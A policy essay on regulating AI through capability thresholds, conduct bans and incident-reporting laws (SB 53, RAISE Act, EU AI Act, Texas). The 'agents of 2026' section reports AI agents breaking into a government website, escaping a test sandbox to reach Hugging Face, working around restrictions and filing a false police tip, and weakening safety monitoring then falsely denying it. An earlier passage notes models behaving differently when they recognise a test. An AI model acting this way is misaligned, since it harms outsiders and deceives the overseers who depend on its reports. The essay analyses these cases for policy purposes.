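A threshold based on test results needs a test that can still distinguish between models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, shows how quickly a test can stop doing so. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%.

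Harder tests have not lasted much longer. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot measure how far past the threshold the model has gone or help set the next one.

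A single score can also hide how often a model fails. Suppose a model always answers 80 of a test's 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. It scores 90% on average on a single try, but about 81% if a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row.

The right performance measure for a threshold depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a computer can run a model repeatedly and needs only one success. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so a test of hacking ability should measure the model's best performance. A threshold for automating research should give more weight to reliability, because a model that makes unpredictable mistakes needs supervision.

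Finding a model's best performance takes effort. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It had also intended its tests to give warning before a model reached a threshold, but found that it could not reliably predict abilities that far ahead. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

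### Closer to a definition

A capability test resembles a behavioural definition, since somebody runs the model and records what it does. But Europe's message count records what a trading firm actually did in the market, while a capability test prompts behaviour in conditions the tester chose, as evidence of what the model could do elsewhere. A model may therefore score low only because the tester was unskilled.

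Capability thresholds are closer to definitions, such as California's test of whether a car is "capable" of driving itself, than to rules triggered by behaviour. Once a model reaches the threshold, the duties apply even if nobody ever uses the dangerous ability. Their main attraction is that the duties can apply before anyone uses a model to make a weapon. Anthropic's threshold for research is partly an exception, since METR could measure how fast models had improved, but the company relied on a forecast when it announced that it had met the threshold.

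### The capability thresholds on the five tests

A threshold that names a dangerous ability covers any model that has it, regardless of how the model was trained or how little computation that took. The tests used to apply the threshold become outdated much faster than the threshold itself. For example, models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier fourteen months after its launch.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The latest is version 3.4 (2026). Few legislatures could revise a law that quickly, and some of the changes made the thresholds clearer. However, Anthropic wrote the revisions itself and would bear the burden of a strict threshold, and one revision removed its promise to pause.

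A developer can avoid triggering a capability threshold by testing badly, even unintentionally. Outside evaluators make this harder if they have enough access. METR had enough access, but the public saw little of the evidence. A perplexity limit would require fewer judgements from testers, but companies could get round it by using reinforcement learning.

No court appears to have decided whether a model crossed a capability threshold. Under SB 53, a judge may eventually have to rule on whether a company followed its own framework, and vague wording would make that difficult.

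Companies can apply capability thresholds before releasing a model, though only after building it. The threshold for research is harder to apply in time, because the risk arises while a company uses the model internally. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, almost four months after the July models that METR thought might already have crossed it.

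## AI rules about conduct and incidents, 2019–2026

Some AI laws apply when a model crosses a capability threshold, even if nobody has misused it. Others apply when someone commits an act, such as deceiving a customer or faking a nude photograph, or when an event occurs that a company must report.

### California's undisclosed bots

California's law on bots took effect on 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The state must also prove that the user wanted to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

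The law still has to define a bot, which it does as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. Casey and Lemley thought this definition far too broad, but the intent test narrows the law's reach considerably, since someone who schedules birthday greetings is not trying to mislead anybody. The test also allows a shop to name its chatbot Emma and let customers believe it is human, provided what it tells them about the goods is true. An AI agent that posts from its owner's ordinary account may not count as a bot if the owner still writes many of the posts.

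### Europe's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives manipulation and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) as examples. The bans cover "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use", so a seller can break a ban before any customer does.

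What a regulator must prove depends on the practice. For manipulation, it must show that the system used manipulative or deceptive techniques that were meant to distort people's behaviour or did so, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. Inferring people's emotions at work or in schools is banned even if no harm is shown, except for medical or safety reasons.

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o by having it guess a researcher's mood through a phone camera. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that this might be illegal in a European school, although a teacher may lawfully read a pupil's face. Ball wants rules about conduct, which would treat fraud the same whatever tool was used, and regards the European list of banned practices as rules about uses of a technology. The comparison with a teacher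 is weaker for software that watches every employee all day, which no manager could do. But Ball is right that the European bans depend on the tool as well as the conduct. They apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, so a simple script that ranks citizens by their unpaid fines may fall outside the ban on social scoring. The Commission's guidance on the banned practices is not binding, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and neither is its guidance on the definition.

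### The ban on nudification

The Digital Omnibus extended the original list to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

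The ban uses the same operative words as the older bans, but what must be proved differs for providers and users of a system. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a user breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by intending the system for that purpose, or by selling, without adequate safeguards, a system that makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

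Three invented products show how this works.

- An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs is illegal whatever filters it has, because that is its intended purpose.
- A general image generator that undresses people whenever a user asks, with no filter, is also illegal, even if its maker never wanted this.
- A general image generator with good filters is legal, even if one user gets round them by rewriting the software. That user breaks the ban.

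For providers, this rule is partly a capability test, because a regulator must find out what the system can readily be made to produce. It also depends on how words such as "realistic", "identifiable" and "adequate" are interpreted. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the ban began before the guidance was final.

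Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, as Jarovsky explains. The maximum fine for a nudification app with an annual turnover of €1 million is therefore €70,000, which may not deter the small operators that the ban seems most clearly aimed at.

### Intent in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which came into force on 1 January 2026, took a narrower approach. Under the Act, nobody may "develop or deploy" an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The Act also forbids developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. For deepfake pornography and child abuse images, the state must show that the developer or distributor had the "sole intent"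 of producing or distributing them, or helping to do so.

The last test would not cover the second of the three products above, the general image generator. Its maker also wants people to use it for holiday cards and logos, so producing illegal images is never the generator's only purpose. The Act probably does not cover a chatbot that talks a lonely user into self-harm either, unless someone intended it to do so.

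The Act defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. The definition adds little here, because someone who builds a program to encourage suicide is just as dangerous if the program only follows a script.

The Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties for violations that cannot be corrected run from $80,000 to $200,000. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) see the investigative powers as the larger change. After a single complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations, so the state can learn a good deal about a product even if intent is hard to prove.

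### Consumer law and Rite Aid

American regulators also use much older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase Congress added to the FTC Act in 1938. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove intent or wait for injury to occur.

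In December 2023 the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

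The FTC could act against Rite Aid without deciding whether its software was AI. It needed a definition only for the order, which had to describe the facial recognition it banned. This kind of enforcement can be slow, and the FTC acted more than three years after Rite Aid had switched the system off.

### What companies must report

Incident duties take less proof than any of the bans, because a company has to report an event whether or not anyone was to blame. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

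1. someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control;
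3. a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without injury or damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same list. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader, covering a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

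| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer establishes the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
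| EU, high-risk systems | The authority in the country where it happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread cases |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems begin.

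New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and starts earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can write regulations that require further reports.

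New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for later ones. Only larger developers face these penalties in either state, so smaller developers must report but are not fined if they fail to.

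The public will see little of these reports because both states exempt them from public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions sent to California's legislators may leave out whatever a company calls a trade secret. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

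### The agents of 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament.

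| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |

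The agent had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

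In July, OpenAI disclosed a more serious intrusion. During a test of hacking ability, its models gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, according to Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet (Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, the intrusion lasted days and OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

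*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes cases in which its own model, Claude, took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police learned of it two months later and called the delay unacceptable.

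### What a rule would have required

Laws against hacking are conduct rules that cover break-ins by any method, but they usually require intent. Australia's Criminal Code, for example, requires that a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter the Medicare site, and the agent is not a person whom a court could convict. The same problem arises with the false tip, because Pennsylvania's false reporting offence applies to someone who knowingly gives false information. The ban on spoofing in futures markets also requires intent, which limits it in the same way.

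A rule about controls would have worked better. American brokers must have automatic checks on every order, and Knight Capital broke that rule by lacking them, regardless of its intent. A similar rule could require companies that run AI agents to prevent them from entering systems without permission and from submitting false information to public authorities. OpenAI would have broken it on 19 June and Anthropic in July. The rule would need to define an agent, but a broad definition would do little harm, since companies should not let simple scripts break into websites either.

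The reporting laws would have required reports of almost none of these events. Nobody died or was physically injured, no known damage came near $1 billion, and the agents' victims were outsiders, whereas California's fourth category concerns deception of the developer. The police tip might have been exempt anyway, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model and may not exceed the computing limit. The Medicare breach could count as serious under the EU's broader definition, but the agent was an internal version working on an Australian website, so it is doubtful that European law applied.

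The closest match to the fourth category is a case OpenAI described on 20 October. According to ABC News, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and if it judges the behaviour benign, no report is due.

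If the laws had covered the Medicare breach, and counting from 12 August, OpenAI's deadline would have been 27 August in California and 15 August in New York. Its email went out 14 days after California's deadline and 26 days after New York's. But neither law would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because both deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that checks its agents' records twice a year could comply and still report an incident six months after it happened. Carmakers can similarly reduce their crash reports by collecting less data. A reporting duty for agents therefore needs a duty to look for incidents too.

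Delay weakens enforcement. The weakness in the Medicare site stayed open to other intruders for nearly three months. Investigators who arrive that late may find that the victim has deleted its server logs and have to rely on the company's own account, as California's DMV did with Cruise. The Australian government also lost time because OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for public tip-offs, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The American laws at least name an office to receive such reports. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

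### User, deployer or developer

In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, one company built the model, ran it and gave it its task, so it was clear who should answer for it. With most agents, different parties will fill these roles. Suppose a travel agency buys access to a model, builds a booking assistant with it and offers the assistant to customers. A customer asks for the cheapest fare, and the assistant guesses an administrator's password on an airline's website. The customer is the user, the travel agency is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer.

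The argument for regulating users is that only they know what they want the system for. Texas leans this way, and under its Act a company is not liable just because another person used its system in a forbidden way. This is fair to a developer whose customer lies about his plans, but it does not address the case of the airline's password, because the customer never asked for a break-in.

Critics of rules about use think they cover too many people. Hyperdimensional quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that checking everyone's use of everything leads to endless paperwork and surveillance, whereas the laboratory can handle a rule about the technology by itself. Someone Ball criticised in the post replied under it that even a conduct rule is broader than a computing limit that picks out a few leading companies. That is true, and regulators can inspect a few companies more easily than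 millions of users. A developer can also correct a fault for every customer at once, but it cannot see every task its customers set and has little control over a model that anyone can download.

The deployer is an intermediate case. The travel agency decided which websites its assistant could reach and whether a person had to approve a login, so it could have prevented the break-in most easily. But if the model had a general tendency to work around restrictions, thousands of deployers would each have to discover and contain it. The European nudification ban seems to divide responsibility best, because it gives each party a duty it can carry out. Providers must build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, users must not set out to make the banned material, and neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

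### Harms that cannot wait

The most serious objection to conduct rules is that some harms are too large or too permanent for a penalty afterwards to be of any use. For example, California requires a report on its second category of incident after more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured, or after $1 billion in damage. The Act's maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million, or 0.1% of that damage threshold.

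The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1984 that liability makes companies careful only up to the value of what they can lose. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a yearly chance of one in a thousand of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. No payment would compensate anyone for a disaster that killed millions.

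Defenders of conduct rules reply that a rule can forbid attempts and dangerous behaviour as well as harm. The FAA charged Raphael Pirker with reckless flying although he had hit nobody, and the nudification ban applies to a product before anyone has used it. Laws against attempts normally require intent, so a ban on creating danger suits AI agents better. Texas follows this approach only partly, because it forbids developing certain systems but bars the attorney general from seeking penalties over one that nobody has deployed.

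Regulators can also collect reports of near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of close calls to NASA since 1976, and the FAA generally does not penalise an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. The Medicare breach was a near miss, since an agent that can enter a statistics site might enter a hospital's systems next. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the state some early information, but developers do not have to report individual close calls.

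Regulators can also grant permission in stages. An agent might start without internet access, then read websites, and only later fill in forms or make purchases, with each step depending on its record at the previous one. California grants robotaxi permissions this way. After its own incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This resembles the DMV's restriction on Waymo, except that Anthropic made the decision alone. Staged permission requires a legal description of who must apply, so part of the definition problem remains. It would also have to cover internal use, since the Medicare agent was never on sale.

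These replies are strong for dangers that appear in small versions first, as most misbehaviour by agents has so far. They are much weaker for someone who uses a model to design a pathogen, because earlier attempts might look like ordinary biology questions and the first clear incident could be the disaster itself. For that kind of danger, a threshold that applies before release has an advantage over any conduct rule because it doesn't depend on an incident happening first.

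### The conduct and incident rules on the five tests

Consumer law has covered new technology best, since a phrase from 1938 was enough to cover facial recognition. The nudification ban should also cover new image generators, because it applies to what they produce. Rules that depend on a person's intent work poorly when an AI agent does something nobody intended.

The EU had to amend the AI Act's list of prohibited practices within two years of adopting the Act, because nothing on the list dealt directly with nudification. New York revised the RAISE Act before it took effect. California's yearly review covers the definition of a frontier model but not the definition of an incident, even though the incident definition has so far proved less useful. New York's office can propose changes to the whole RAISE Act.

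A company can avoid Texas's "sole intent" test by giving its product a second purpose. It can also easily weaken a reporting duty by not looking for incidents, though this probably makes the company less safe. The nudification ban is harder to avoid, because it is meant to make companies add good filters.

Few of these rules have reached a court. Rite Aid settled, and the first fines under the nudification ban are unlikely before the guidelines are final. Texas and New York do not let private individuals sue under their Acts, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so courts will rarely apply these laws unless state officials sue.

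The European bans can apply before anyone is hurt, and the FTC can act on a likely injury, although it took years to act against Rite Aid. SB 53 had been in force for almost six months when the agent entered the Medicare site, but the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the entry.
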